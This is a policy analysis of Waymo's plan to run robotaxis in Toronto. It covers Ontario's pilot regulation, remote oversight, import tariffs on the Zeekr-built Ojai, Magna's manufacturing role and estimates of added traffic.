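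Waymo's recalls over work zones make that plan worth reading closely, but the city could not reject it. City staff noted that the regulation gives Toronto no part in approving a test and no way to opt out. The ministry also does not share companies' annual reports with municipalities. Those reports cover distance driven, road types, weather, collisions and disengagements, when the system unexpectedly hands over control or a person takes over. They would be some of the best evidence of whether Waymo was ready to remove its specialists, but the city would depend on Waymo to provide them.

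The form and guide contain no rule on fares and set no limit on driving in snow or rain. They mention weather only as something companies have to report. An older Ontario Ministry of Transportation page, *Ontario's Automated Vehicle Pilot Program*, warned that some conditions "may prevent driverless testing in bad weather" but did not name them. Any limit on Waymo's winter driving would have to come from the operating limits the company declares or from a condition the Registrar adds to its approval.

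The approval for Magna's three-wheeled delivery vehicle, which is about the size of a large cargo bike, gives some idea of what the Registrar might require. According to the staff report, the vehicle was to travel at no more than 32 km/h, stay on streets with a speed limit of 40 km/h or less, and never turn left. A supervisor in a second car would follow each vehicle, and a remote operator in Toronto could take full control. Magna was to start with one or two vehicles and needed the ministry's consent for every increase, up to a planned 20.

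Approving the fleet in stages would be more practical than having a staffed car follow every robotaxi, which would prevent Waymo from running a useful taxi service. The Registrar could examine several months of results from 20 cars before allowing 200. Waymo usually expands gradually anyway.

### Whether Waymo's remote assistance is enough

Waymo's staff advise its cars remotely but do not normally drive them. When the software cannot interpret a scene, such as a row of cones that seems to block every lane, the car requests remote assistance. An employee looks at the camera images and a three-dimensional view of the street, then answers a question or suggests a path. Waymo said in 2024 that its software can reject the advice and stays in control of the car throughout. This makes a delay on the data link less dangerous than it would be if the employee were steering.

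In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. About half of the assistants were in the Philippines. With more than 40 cars per assistant, the assistants cannot watch every car continuously.

Whether Ontario would accept this depends on which ministry description of oversight the Registrar follows. The form requires a "direct oversight function" that can bring the car to a safe stop, for example through a remote control and communication link. The Government of Ontario's *Automated Vehicle Pilot Program* page states that companies must be able to "monitor and control the vehicle if required". On its older page, the ministry wanted "full human oversight" whenever a driverless car was on a public road.

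Waymo should be able to satisfy the form if it can show that its staff can order a moving car to pull over. The words "if required" suggest that occasional help is enough. But if the Registrar expects full oversight of every car, Waymo would need far more staff. If "control" means steering remotely, Waymo would have to add a method it has avoided in normal service.

Ontario's separate pilot for automated trucks supports a more flexible interpretation. The pilot's conditions allow a remote assistant to start a safe stop, move a truck out of the way or advise it to change lanes around construction, but forbid remote control for regular driving. Waymo uses remote assistants in a similar way. However, the pilot requires the assistant to be in the truck or elsewhere in Ontario. If the Registrar imposed the same location requirement on robotaxis, Waymo could not use its staff in the Philippines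 to assist cars in Toronto.

The number of remote assistants matters most when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests to confirm that they could cross that some were left standing in the street, waiting for an answer. Ordering those cars to stop safely would not have helped, because they had already stopped. An ice storm could cause the same problem in Toronto, so the Registrar should find out how many requests Waymo's staff can answer at once and what the cars do while they wait.

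### Who has to own the cars

The regulation also restricts who can apply, and the restrictions suit an inventor testing a prototype better than a taxi company. A company that has converted ordinary cars into automated ones can apply only if it owns them and satisfies the Registrar that it knows how to do the conversion properly. If the cars were built as automated vehicles, only their original manufacturer can apply, and it must also own them.

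Waymo's Jaguars are conversions, since Jaguar built the I-Pace as an ordinary electric car. Waymo therefore qualifies if it owns the cars and the Registrar accepts it as the converter. Ownership should be simple to prove, but it is less clear who counts as the converter if a contractor such as Magna installs the equipment, because the regulation does not mention contractors. It seems sensible to treat the company that designs the system and directs the work as the converter, but Waymo would be safer if the Registrar agreed to this in writing.

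Element Fleet Management's role should not cause difficulty as long as it only looks after the cars. Vorano reported that Element will handle maintenance, customer service and other operations, and the regulation does not require owners to repair or clean their own vehicles. Element also buys vehicles and leases them to other companies. Leasing could help Waymo pay for a large fleet, but a leasing company that neither built nor converted the cars could not get approval for them. For this pilot, "owner" includes an operator, but the Highway Traffic Act uses "operator" for companies that run commercial vehicles such as trucks and buses, so this probably would not help Waymo with leased cars.

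A literal reading of the regulation would let only the carmaker test a car built with Waymo's system already installed, and only while the carmaker still owned it. Waymo can avoid this restriction by adding its system after the car is built. Otherwise, Ontario would have to change the rule, which it has already left out of its regulation for trucks.

### Whether a paid ride can be a test

The words "only for testing purposes" could mean that Waymo has to learn something from every trip. Carrying paying passengers would then be compatible with testing, since Waymo has to find out how its cars cope with people who request pickups in awkward places or leave a door open. But "only" could also rule out any other purpose, including earning money from fares.

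Gatik's grocery trucks are the best precedent for the more generous reading, because they show that the ministry was willing to let test vehicles do useful work for a large business. The trucks made more than 150,000 automated deliveries for Loblaw under the pilot between January 2020 and October 2022, always with a safety driver on board, according to the city's staff report. In October 2022, Gatik announced that it had begun running some trucks with nobody in the driver's seat.

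But Gatik's grocery trucks have no passengers who could be injured, and Loblaw could negotiate terms with the company in a way that a person hailing a ride cannot. Ontario has also allowed passengers in test vehicles. The Whitby shuttle carried people between a commuter train station and nearby neighbourhoods, but an attendant on board could take over. A paid public service with no staff in the vehicle would go further than either the trucks or the shuttle.

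The 50 trucks that Gatik began rolling out in 2025 are a weaker precedent because they probably fall under a different pilot. BNN Bloomberg placed them in the same pilot as Waymo, but since August 2025 Ontario has had a separate truck pilot for vehicles over 4,500 kilograms. The truck pilot's conditions expressly allow "commercial activities during testing", and its regulation omits the phrase "only for testing purposes".

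An opponent of paid rides could point out that Ontario explicitly stated that automated trucks could do commercial work, then extended the car pilot less than four months later without adding a similar statement. Waymo could reply that the truck conditions only spelled out what the ministry had already allowed Gatik to do. That argument is reasonable, but building a taxi business on it would be a large risk.

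California avoids the problem by issuing separate permits. As Forster explains, a company needs one permit to test driverless cars, another to carry passengers during the tests, and a third to charge fares. Ontario has no equivalent of the last two. In December 2025, a Waymo spokesperson told CityNews that the company was advocating for Canadian rules that would support a commercial driverless service, according to Tech Newsday's *Waymo eyes Canada as next market for robotaxi expansion* (2025). The law firm Osler argues in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that comprehensive regulations must come before driverless vehicles can use Canadian roads.

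Waymo could postpone the question by offering free rides. It has promised "first riders" in 2028 but has not said that they will pay. If volunteers rode for free and reported on their trips, Waymo would have a much stronger case that it was still testing. It would then meet its stated goal, though Toronto would not yet have a commercial taxi service.

### The stricter rules for trucks

The truck pilot also shows what Ontario might require if it writes new rules for robotaxis. The province created the pilot through Regulation 161/25 (Government of Ontario, 2025). The pilot's rules are newer than those for cars, and most are stricter.

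| | Cars, including Waymo's | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
| End of pilot | 13 October 2027 | 1 August 2035 |
| Evidence needed before driverless testing | Company's declaration, based on earlier tests | Two years of supervised testing in Ontario and 100,000 km in North America |
| Commercial use | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Minimum insurance | $5 million | $10 million |
| Deadline for reporting a collision to the province | 10 days | 24 hours |
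| Location of remote staff | Not specified | Ontario |
| Weather | Company declares its limits | Ministry approves the conditions in advance |
| City's influence on the rules | None guaranteed | Can recommend safety restrictions |

Waymo could easily meet the 100,000-kilometre requirement, since 50 test cars each driving 150 kilometres a day would cover that distance in about two weeks. The obstacle would be the requirement for two years of supervised testing in Ontario. Even if the two years had started when the cars first appeared on Toronto's streets, they would end in the autumn of 2028. Mapping with people driving probably would not count as supervised testing, so the two years would end later than that.

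Waymo would then start driverless tests at about the time it hopes to carry riders, and it might have to start them away from downtown. The ministry's examples of higher-risk conditions for trucks include transit routes, school zones, darkness, bad weather, and places with many pedestrians or cyclists, all of which a robotaxi service in central Toronto would encounter.

The two-year rule does not apply to Waymo, because the truck pilot covers only certain kinds of truck. If Ontario adopted a similar rule for cars, it might also be flexible. The truck conditions set two years as a minimum, but the accompanying guidance describes it as something the ministry "could consider". But if a new car pilot kept the minimum and did not count Waymo's American experience, Waymo would almost certainly miss 2028. Toronto would then get two winters of supervised driving before any car drove without a specialist.

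Another truck rule would work badly for robotaxis. If a truck crashes in automated mode, it must stay off the road until the company and the ministry have worked out the cause and the ministry allows it back. Other drivers often run into the back of Waymo's cars, so the same rule would take cars out of service for crashes they didn't cause. A rule limited to serious crashes, or to those the automated car may have caused, would make more sense for a taxi fleet.

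### What happens after October 2027

The car pilot was originally due to end at the start of 2026, after ten years. On 27 November 2025, about five weeks before then, the Government of Ontario (2025) extended it to 13 October 2027 through Regulation 268/25. The regulation replaced one sentence and took effect the same day. Ontario could do this again at short notice, so the expiry date alone does not make Waymo's plan unrealistic.

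The amendment left the rest of the regulation unchanged, including a requirement that the minister finish evaluating the pilot before 1 January 2026. The results should help Ontario decide whether to extend or replace the pilot, although the evaluation would have finished months before Waymo joined.

Larger changes have taken the ministry much longer. In September 2021, it proposed amendments to the pilot and to the rules for vehicle permits. The Ontario Ministry of Transportation's notice, *Automated Vehicles Pilot Project* (2021), reports that it received eight comments. Supporters wanted to expand the pilot and allow small delivery devices, while critics worried about the devices' speed and weight, pedestrian safety and insurance. The ministry described the response as generally positive but decided on 8 August 2025 not to proceed, nearly four years after the proposal. If new rules for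 robotaxis took as long, starting today, they would arrive in late 2030.

The province has said little about its intentions. In April 2026, Premier Doug Ford's government did not answer the *Toronto Star*'s questions about Waymo, according to blogTO (2026). Forster described the pilot's future as uncertain on 9 October, a week before Waymo's announcement. Ontario has admitted a company that plans to carry riders in 2028, which is some sign that it expects testing to continue past 2027. But it has not promised that, and Waymo could still have a fleet in Toronto without permission to use it.

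If the pilot regulation lapsed, Waymo's approval and the regulation's ban on unapproved automated vehicles would lapse with it. Waymo still would not be free to operate, because Ontario's stunt-driving rules prohibit driving with the driver out of the driver's seat, and the exemption for driverless cars comes from the pilot regulation. The Highway Traffic Act also assumes that a vehicle has a driver. Waymo and its insurer would be unwise to run a service in that legal gap.

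Ontario has three main choices before then. It could extend the current pilot, which would let Waymo apply for driverless testing and perhaps offer free rides. It could add permission to charge fares, with conditions on safety and reporting. Or it could write a new regulation similar to the truck pilot, which would probably delay the launch unless Ontario gave Waymo credit for its American experience.

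Ontario's decision will affect Waymo well before the first riders, because the current regulation ends just before the winter of 2027–28. If the regulation lapses for even a few months, Waymo could lose its last full winter of testing before a 2028 launch.

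## The cars, Magna's part in making them, and federal vehicle rules

Whatever Ontario decides, Waymo needs cars it can legally import into Canada, because no Canadian factory makes its models. In its announcement, Waymo called Magna International, the car-parts maker based in Aurora, Ontario, "our manufacturing partner", but only in a list of existing ties to Canada. It did not give Magna a role in Toronto or promise any production in Ontario. The two companies finish Waymo's cars in Arizona. Production of the newest model begins in a Chinese factory, which could complicate its import into Canada.

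### What Magna does for Waymo

Magna assembled Waymo's I-Pace cars for Jaguar at its plant in Graz, Austria, where it builds whole cars under contract for other brands. It then helped turn them into robotaxis in the United States. In August 2024, all of that final assembly still took place at a Magna site in Detroit, according to the Phoenix television station ABC15, which cited Forbes.

Magna and Waymo have since opened a plant in Mesa, near Phoenix. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025) gave the plant's floor area as 239,000 square feet (about 22,200 square metres) and said the plant had created "hundreds of jobs". *Waymo taps Magna for new Arizona robotaxi plant* (Balakrishnan, 2024) reported that Magna's Dave Niemiec had forecast hundreds of jobs. Neither company gave an exact number.

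Cars reach Mesa without Waymo's equipment. Workers there install the sensors and computers, and the system then goes through validation and commissioning, the final checks before a car can carry riders. Waymo says that cars for its Phoenix service drive themselves out of the building and can pick up passengers less than 30 minutes later. It ships the others to local depots, where they can enter service within hours. A finished car could probably be ready almost as quickly in Toronto, so any long wait there would come from the law and local testing.

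In May 2025, Waymo had more than 1,500 cars in service and planned to build over 2,000 more Jaguars by the end of 2026. Waymo expects the plant to build tens of thousands of robotaxis a year at full capacity, but a year later it was still working towards that level. At 20,000 a year, the plant could build 500 cars for Toronto in about nine days. The Toronto launch would therefore bring Magna little extra assembly work, and that work would be in Arizona.

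Magna has also been an investor in Waymo since Waymo's first outside funding round in 2020, as has CPP Investments, which invests the pension contributions of most Canadian workers outside Quebec. According to Balakrishnan (2024), in *Waymo raises US$5.6 billion to expand U.S. robotaxi service*, Waymo did not say whether the two had added to their stakes when it raised another US$5.6 billion in 2024. Balakrishnan did not report how much either had invested. Both would gain if Waymo became more valuable, but successful launches in London or Tokyo would help them as much as one in Toronto.

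Magna's delivery pilot in Toronto was a separate project that used Magna's own driving system. Magna planned to run the small electric vehicles from 26 May 2025 until at least December, but they operated from June to October, according to Global News' *Magna’s automated vehicles faced construction and red light issues*. Residents told the city about a vehicle that did not turn right on a red light and others that hesitated too long at stop signs and construction signs. The province had received no reports of collisions or traffic violations. City staff had to rely on residents' accounts because Magna did not invite them to observe the vehicles.

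Magna ended the pilot that autumn. The City of Toronto's *Correspondence Update on the Automated Vehicle Pilot Program* (2025) gives no reason, though it notes that city council had told the premier and the transport minister of its objection and received no reply. Unlike Waymo's plan, the pilot had offered Toronto the prospect of local vehicle production. Magna hoped to move production to a building it had inside the delivery area, according to the City of Toronto staff report that preceded the launch.

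### The cars Waymo could bring to Toronto

Waymo is mapping Toronto with Jaguars but has not disclosed which model will carry the city's first riders.

Jaguar has stopped making the I-Pace, and Waymo received its last delivery in early 2025. The construction-zone recall of June 2026 covered 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation system, so Waymo had probably fitted out most of its remaining Jaguars by then. It could still move a few hundred from American cities to Toronto, but the newest would be about three years old in 2028.

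Waymo's newest model is the Ojai, a four-seat electric van with the sixth-generation system, developed with Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. The partnership dates from 2021, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026). Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) describes a low step, a flat floor, wide doors like an elevator's, braille labels and a handle built into the seat for people who need support getting in. It does not mention a ramp. The van should be easier than a Jaguar for riders who are blind or unsteady on their feet, but it may not help those who cannot leave a wheelchair.

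The Ojai is also much cheaper. Morgan Stanley estimated its cost at about US$125,000, compared with US$200,000 for a finished Jaguar, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*. The van reportedly costs about US$38,000, and Waymo's equipment should cost less than US$20,000. The remaining US$67,000 or more would cover costs such as installation, shipping and American tariffs, so the total is a rough guide. On those estimates, 500 Ojais would cost US$37.5 million less than 500 Jaguars.

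Waymo first offered the Ojai to selected riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and planned to add Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego. By August 2026 it had opened the van to all its American riders, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Opens Zeekr Ojai Robotaxi to All US Riders*. Another possibility is the Ioniq 5, which Waymo has been testing. Hyundai has said it will build those cars in Georgia.

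| Model | Origin of the base car | Waymo's system | Main difficulty in Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar I-Pace | Austria, out of production | Fifth generation | Ageing cars with older sensors |
| Ojai | China | Sixth generation | Import permits and political opposition |
| Hyundai Ioniq 5 | United States | Sixth generation | Canadian tariff, and still in testing in July 2026 |

The Ojai is the most likely choice, because it is cheaper than the Jaguar and further along than the Hyundai Ioniq 5. If Canadian politicians turned against Chinese-built cars, the Ioniq 5 would be the natural substitute. Waymo could also start with a small fleet of Jaguars and replace them later. To test its chosen model in Toronto snow before carrying riders in 2028, Waymo would have to bring it to the city by the winter of 2027–28.

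### What the federal government checks

Under the Motor Vehicle Safety Act, companies test their own vehicles, keep the records and certify that each vehicle meets Canadian standards. Transport Canada, the federal transport department, does not approve car models before companies sell them. Government inspectors can check the records and test vehicles afterwards, and the minister can order a company to correct a safety defect, including one in automated-driving technology. Transport Canada's *Canada's Safety Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles 2.0* describes this system and says that an automated car that meets existing standards can enter the country permanently.

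Those standards mostly cover the car itself, such as its brakes, lights and crash protection. They don't test how well the software drives, such as whether it can handle a streetcar stop. Ontario is mainly responsible for judging that.

A car that is legal in the United States may need changes for Canada. For example, Canada requires daytime running lights and an anti-theft immobiliser, and the United States requires neither. Jaguar sold the I-Pace in Canada, so the basic design can meet Canadian standards, but Waymo's cars were American versions with a lot of added equipment. Waymo has not said whether it has certified the Jaguars or the Ojai for Canada.

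It may not need to do so yet. A company can temporarily import a car that does not meet every standard if the car is for testing and Transport Canada accepts a declaration before the car reaches the border. Magna brought in its delivery vehicles this way and could use each one in Canada for up to a year under the permit. That would be long enough for mapping and some supervised testing, but it would not suit a taxi service, which needs cars that can stay in the country.

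The minister can also exempt a model from particular standards for a limited period, with conditions. Under the Government of Canada's *Motor Vehicle Safety Act* (2018), the exemption must promote new safety features or new kinds of vehicles and technology without substantially reducing safety. A senior Transport Canada official decides on the minister's behalf, according to the department's *Process for Seeking Exemptions from Canada Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*. The exemption covers the technical standards but not the rest of the regulations.

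Waymo would probably need such an exemption if it removed the steering wheel and pedals, because several standards are written for cars with a human driver. The brake standard, for example, is written for cars with a foot pedal. The Jaguar and the current Ojai both have ordinary controls, so this is not an immediate problem. Those controls also allow a specialist to take over during supervised testing and Waymo's staff to drive a stranded car off the streetcar tracks.

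Transport Canada has voluntary guidance for driving software, but no binding standard. It published a safety assessment for automated driving systems in February 2019, according to a presentation by Burns of Transport Canada. Companies can use the assessment to review areas such as operating limits, testing and cyber security, but it has no pass mark.

A stricter system is coming, though probably not by 2028. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) report in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that a United Nations body adopted the first global regulation for automated driving on 24 June 2026. They expect Canada to update its standards "in the coming years". The draft regulation required companies to manage safety throughout development, submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) and monitor their cars in service. Transport Canada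 consulted the public on the draft until May and said that, if the UN adopted it, Canada would have to develop national rules that included all or part of it.

The department would still have to draft a Canadian version, publish it for comment and issue the final rule. Waymo could well start carrying riders before that process ends. If so, Ontario would be approving driverless cars without a federal review of their safety case.

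### Whether Canada would treat the Ojai as Chinese

Canada imposed a 100% surtax on Chinese electric cars in October 2024, then replaced it with a quota on 1 March 2026 under a trade arrangement with China. Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Import Control List (2026-1)* (2026) requires a permit for each shipment. Importers pay the ordinary tariff of 6.1% on up to 49,000 vehicles in the first year. Once they have used that quota, no more can enter until the next quota begins.

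The quota applies to vehicles that "originate" in China, so whether it covers the Ojai depends on the van's legal origin. Zeekr makes the chassis, body, battery pack and motors in Ningbo and ships the unfinished vans to Mesa, according to Electric Cars Report. Transport Topics reports that they leave China without self-driving or connectivity technology, which Waymo adds in Arizona.

The order refers to Canada's rules on country-of-origin labels, which are generally based on where a product was substantially manufactured. Canadian customs officials would probably treat the Ojai as Chinese, because almost everything that makes it a motor vehicle comes from Ningbo. Waymo could argue that the Ojai was substantially manufactured in Arizona, because the van is not a robotaxi without its computers, and because the Chinese base vehicle accounts for less than a third of Morgan Stanley's estimated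 cost. But some of the remaining cost may be tariffs and overheads. Waymo would be wise to ask customs officials for a ruling before it ships a fleet.

Waymo might save money if its vans count as Chinese rather than American. It would then pay only the ordinary tariff, about US$7,600 on a US$125,000 van, but would need permits. Canada charges an additional 25% surtax on vehicles from the United States, part of its response to American tariffs. That would add US$31,250 per van, or more than US$15 million for 500 vans.

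The surtax would also affect the Georgia-built Ioniq 5. It does not apply to a car's Canadian and Mexican content, which the government assumes to be 15% of the value unless the importer can show more. The effective rate is about 21% for a car that meets the content rules of CUSMA, the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico. Companies that make cars in Canada can import a set number of American-made vehicles without the surtax, according to the *Order Amending the United States Surtax Remission Order (Motor Vehicles 2025)* (Canada Gazette, 2025). Neither Waymo nor Hyundai has a car factory in Canada, so they are unlikely to qualify. In the spring, the government issued the *United States Surtax Remission Order (Motor Vehicles 2026)* (Canada Gazette, 2026) to provide further relief, which suggests it expected the surtax to last. A trade deal with Washington could remove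 the surtax before 2028.

The quota should be large enough for Waymo. It grows by 6.5% a year, to about 55,600 vehicles in the year starting March 2028, and 500 Ojais would use less than 1% of that. The government will reserve a growing share of the quota for cars priced at $35,000 or less. The Ojai costs too much to qualify, but even in the fifth year half the quota will remain open to more expensive vehicles. Under the rules announced in February 2026, importers must be Canadian residents, manufacturers or a foreign manufacturer's Canadian agent, according to GHY's *Canada Issues Official Quota Rules for Chinese EVs* (2026). Waymo could presumably import the vans through a Canadian subsidiary, which would also have to satisfy Ontario's rule on who owns the cars.

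Politics is a bigger risk than the size of the quota. In late November 2026, as the first vehicles under the quota were about to arrive, Brian Kingston of the Canadian Vehicle Manufacturers' Association asked a parliamentary committee to end the partnership with China. Trinh (2026), in *Concerns Canada’s EV policy opens door to Chinese ‘Trojan horse’*, reported his warning that Chinese companies would use electric cars to establish themselves and then sell petrol models too. His association represents Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, which would compete with those imports. If the government agreed and restored the 100% surtax, the surtax would add about US$125,000 to the cost of each Ojai, and Waymo would almost certainly choose another car.

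Security rules could also affect the van. On 18 November, the federal transport minister said Canada would review where Chinese electric vehicles may drive, according to Global News' *Canada to review where Chinese EVs are allowed to drive* (2026). Premier Doug Ford, whose government would have to approve Waymo's driverless testing, often calls Chinese electric vehicles "spy cars". When The Wire China examined the issue, the federal government had said it was looking at rules for connected vehicles but had not proposed any. In June, Transport Canada was still pointing to voluntary cyber-security guidance from 2020 and its work with the UN, according to Bronskill's *Connected vehicle data 'can have intelligence value' to adversaries* (2026).

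The "spy car" objection is weaker for the Ojai than for an unmodified Chinese car because the vans arrive without Chinese connectivity hardware or sensors, and Waymo installs its own. Waymo does this to comply with a US ban on connected vehicles and related technology linked to China. The Ojai would probably be allowed if Canada copied the American approach, but it could be restricted if Canada targeted every vehicle of Chinese origin, as the quota does, regardless of whose cameras and data links it uses. A ban near military or government sites might be only an inconvenience in most of Toronto, but a wider ban could make the van useless as a taxi.

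### How much Canadian industry would gain

The claim that the launch benefits Canadian industry is partly true. Magna earns money from finishing the cars and owns a stake in Waymo, and some of the profit should reach its headquarters in Ontario. But the assembly jobs are in Arizona, the vans come from China, and Waymo designs the driving system in California. Element's work in Toronto is the clearest local gain, but it is limited to running the fleet.

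Magna could in theory fit out Toronto's vans in Ontario. Waymo would then pay Canadian tariffs on a US$38,000 base vehicle instead of a US$125,000 finished one, saving about US$5,300 per van. It would also avoid any American tariff on the base vehicle. For 500 vans, the Canadian saving would be about US$2.7 million, which is unlikely to justify a second plant while the Mesa plant has room to grow. A second plant would be easier to justify if Waymo planned to supply several Canadian cities, but it has announced only Toronto.

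Waabi, a Canadian company, is developing a rival system. Raquel Urtasun, a University of Toronto computer scientist who had led Uber's self-driving research in Toronto, founded it there in 2021. Waabi began with automated trucks and expanded into robotaxis in January 2026, when it raised US$750 million. Uber promised up to US$250 million more as Waabi reaches agreed milestones, and the companies plan to put at least 25,000 Waabi-driven robotaxis on Uber's app. They did not name a city or a launch date.

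That figure is about six times Waymo's present fleet, but it is only a plan. Waabi matters to Canada because of where it does its engineering. If its system succeeds, more of the research jobs, patents and profits would be in Toronto than if Waymo supplied the same rides.

Waymo's arrival could make it harder for Waabi to win riders in its home city, since people may already have Waymo's app by the time Waabi is ready. It could also help Waabi. If Ontario settles whether companies can charge for driverless rides, Waabi would benefit without having to campaign for it, and Uber would have a strong reason to offer Torontonians a competing robotaxi. It therefore matters to Canadian industry that any new rules are open to both companies and don't depend on experience that only Waymo has. Even then, the cars might not be Canadian, because Waabi develops the driving system and relies on other companies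 to build the vehicles.

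## Traffic, and what the city can regulate

Robotaxis would probably add some traffic in Toronto, because they drive long distances without passengers and some of their riders would otherwise take transit. An initial fleet of a few hundred would be too small to change traffic across the city, but a single stalled car can block a streetcar line. Toronto controls its kerbs and licenses ride-hailing companies, but its licensing by-law is written for cars with drivers, and Ontario can override the city's rules.

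### How much traffic robotaxis would add

Toronto has good evidence on a similar service, ride-hailing. *The Transportation Impacts of Vehicle-for-Hire* (City of Toronto, 2024) uses Uber and Lyft records that cover drivers' whole shifts, including the time between passengers. In September 2024, about 26,300 ride-hailing cars made 212,000 trips on an average day. The cars accounted for 14.2% of traffic downtown, 3.6% in the suburbs and 4.5% across the city.

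*How Much Ridehail Travel Is Deadheading* (Young, Allen and Wang, 2026) found that ride-hailing cars drove more than 3 million kilometres a day in Toronto in 2025, including about 1.08 million without a passenger, while drivers waited for a request or headed to a pickup. The city's study found that empty driving had increased since 2022, partly because the number of cars grew faster than the number of trips.

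*Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed the monthly totals that Waymo reports to California's utilities regulator. About 45% of the distance was driven empty, close to the share for ordinary taxis, according to Streetsblog (2026). In theory, a robotaxi company should do better, because it decides how many cars to send out, pays for the electricity when they drive empty, and can direct the whole fleet at once. David Zipper, a transport writer, told Streetsblog that industry insiders had assured him empty driving would fall to very low levels.

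The study covered 13.8 million trips and 138.8 million kilometres between August 2023 and December 2025, according to Ars Technica's *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic*. That is about 10 kilometres of driving per trip, 4.5 of them without a passenger. Toronto's figure of one-third for Uber and Lyft is not strictly comparable, because it leaves out driving with the app off, such as a driver's journey from home.

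If a share *e* of all driving is empty, a passenger trip of *L* kilometres requires *L*/(1 − *e*) kilometres of driving in total. At Waymo's Californian share of 45%, a robotaxi would drive 6/0.55, or 10.9, kilometres for a 6-kilometre trip. The amount of extra driving depends on how the passenger would otherwise have travelled.

| Alternative to the robotaxi | Driving without the robotaxi | Driving with it | Added |
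|---|---|---|---|
| Uber or Lyft, one-third empty | 9.0 km | 10.9 km | 1.9 km |
| Passenger's own car | 6.0 km | 10.9 km | 4.9 km |
| Streetcar or subway | 0 km | 10.9 km | 10.9 km |

The figure for a private car doesn't include looking for parking, but Young and colleagues cite estimates that drivers do this on only 5–6% of vehicle trips.

Suppose 100 people switch to robotaxis for trips of this length, 70 from Uber, 20 from transit and 10 from their own cars. Total driving would rise from 690 kilometres to about 1,090, and the 20 former transit riders would account for more than half of the increase.

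There is little evidence on how robotaxi riders would otherwise travel, so ride-hailing is the best guide. The City of Toronto estimated that 41% to 61% of ride-hailing users would take transit if the service did not exist, based on a survey of users and a University of Toronto transport model. Toronto had 87 million ride-hailing trips in 2025. At those shares, people might have made 36 to 53 million of them by transit. The Toronto Transit Commission (TTC) provided 413 million trips that year.

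Transit did not simply lose all of those riders to Uber and Lyft. In the same study, 34% of users said they had used a ride to connect to transit, and 28% of ride-hailing trips would have taken at least half an hour longer by transit. Waymo's first Toronto riders would probably come mostly from Uber, because Waymo's fares are still higher, but the risk to transit grows if those fares fall. Norton wrote in The Globe and Mail that slow streetcars are "a selling point" for robotaxi companies.

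Supporters of shared fleets reply that one robotaxi could replace several private cars and their parking spaces. Each Waymo car makes about 18 trips a day, based on totals Casaletto reported, compared with about 8 for a Toronto ride-hailing car. The city's study also found that taxis and ride-hailing help some households own fewer cars or none.

Fewer cars can still mean more driving. In 2015, the International Transport Forum, a policy body linked to the OECD, simulated replacing Lisbon's private cars and buses with shared self-driving cars. With pooled rides and the metro still running, the city needed only about a tenth as many cars and almost no street parking, yet total driving rose by about 6%. With no pooling and no metro, it rose by 89%. Waymo is much closer to the version without pooling, since each car normally carries one party at a time. Toronto could still gain from freed parking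 space, but only if enough people sold their cars and the city used the space for something else.

Studies of actual congestion have produced different results. In 2019, Erhardt and colleagues estimated that traffic delay in San Francisco had grown by 62% between 2010 and 2016, but would have grown by only 22% without ride-hailing. An earlier City of Toronto study found minimal changes in travel times while ride-hailing use grew by 96% over a year and a half, according to Global News. The 2024 study found that more ride-hailing cars downtown had coincided with worse congestion, but that roadwork and changes in commuting made their effect hard to isolate.

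The size of Waymo's fleet will matter more than any of these percentages. If 500 robotaxis each drove 200 kilometres a day, they would cover 100,000 kilometres, or about 3% of the present ride-hailing total and 0.15% of all driving in Toronto. Even if they were as concentrated downtown as Uber and Lyft cars are, they would make up about 0.5% of traffic there, and some of their trips would replace Uber trips. Ride-hailing drivers already cover more than a million kilometres a day without passengers, so the city could reduce traffic more by cutting that empty driving than by keeping Waymo out.

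### Blocked streets, streetcars and fire engines

Even a small fleet can cause serious delays if a car stops on a streetcar track, because streetcars cannot steer around it. On a line with a streetcar every four minutes, a robotaxi that blocks the track for 20 minutes would hold up about five streetcars.

San Francisco has the longest record of such problems. By August 2023, its fire department had logged 55 incidents that year in which robotaxis interfered with its crews by stopping in front of fire engines or driving into emergency scenes. The cars belonged to Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its robotaxi business.

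On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers and turned off traffic signals across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a backlog of requests to remote staff left other cars waiting in intersections, and Waymo suspended the service that evening.

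Waymo then said it would give its software information about power failures so that the cars could cross dark signals more decisively, and that it would revise its emergency procedures. Those changes should reduce the number of requests in the next blackout, but they did not help the cars that got stuck in floodwater the following November.

A law California passed in 2024, before the blackout, also gives officials more power over stalled fleets. Since July 2026, emergency officials have been able to order robotaxis out of an area, and the company must pass the order to its cars within two minutes. Police can send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

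Toronto has had milder trouble with automated vehicles. In a letter to the province, Curtis, the acting head of the city's transportation department, described problems with Magna's delivery vehicles and an earlier automated shuttle, including abrupt stops, turn signals that did not work and a vehicle that shut down in a live traffic lane and could not move aside. The letter is dated October 2024 but discusses Magna's 2025 pilot, so Curtis almost certainly wrote it in October 2025. Waymo uses different vehicles and software, so these problems don't predict how often its taxis would stall.

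### Whether the city's licensing by-law covers Waymo

Toronto's licensing by-law appears to cover Waymo as a company, but it is unclear how it would apply to a car without a driver. *Toronto Municipal Code Chapter 546, Licensing of Vehicles-for-Hire* (City of Toronto, 2024) defines a "private transportation company" as anyone who offers, or accepts requests for, rides in a private vehicle for hire. The by-law was written with Uber and Lyft in mind, but a company that takes bookings through its own app and sends its own cars seems to fit that definition.

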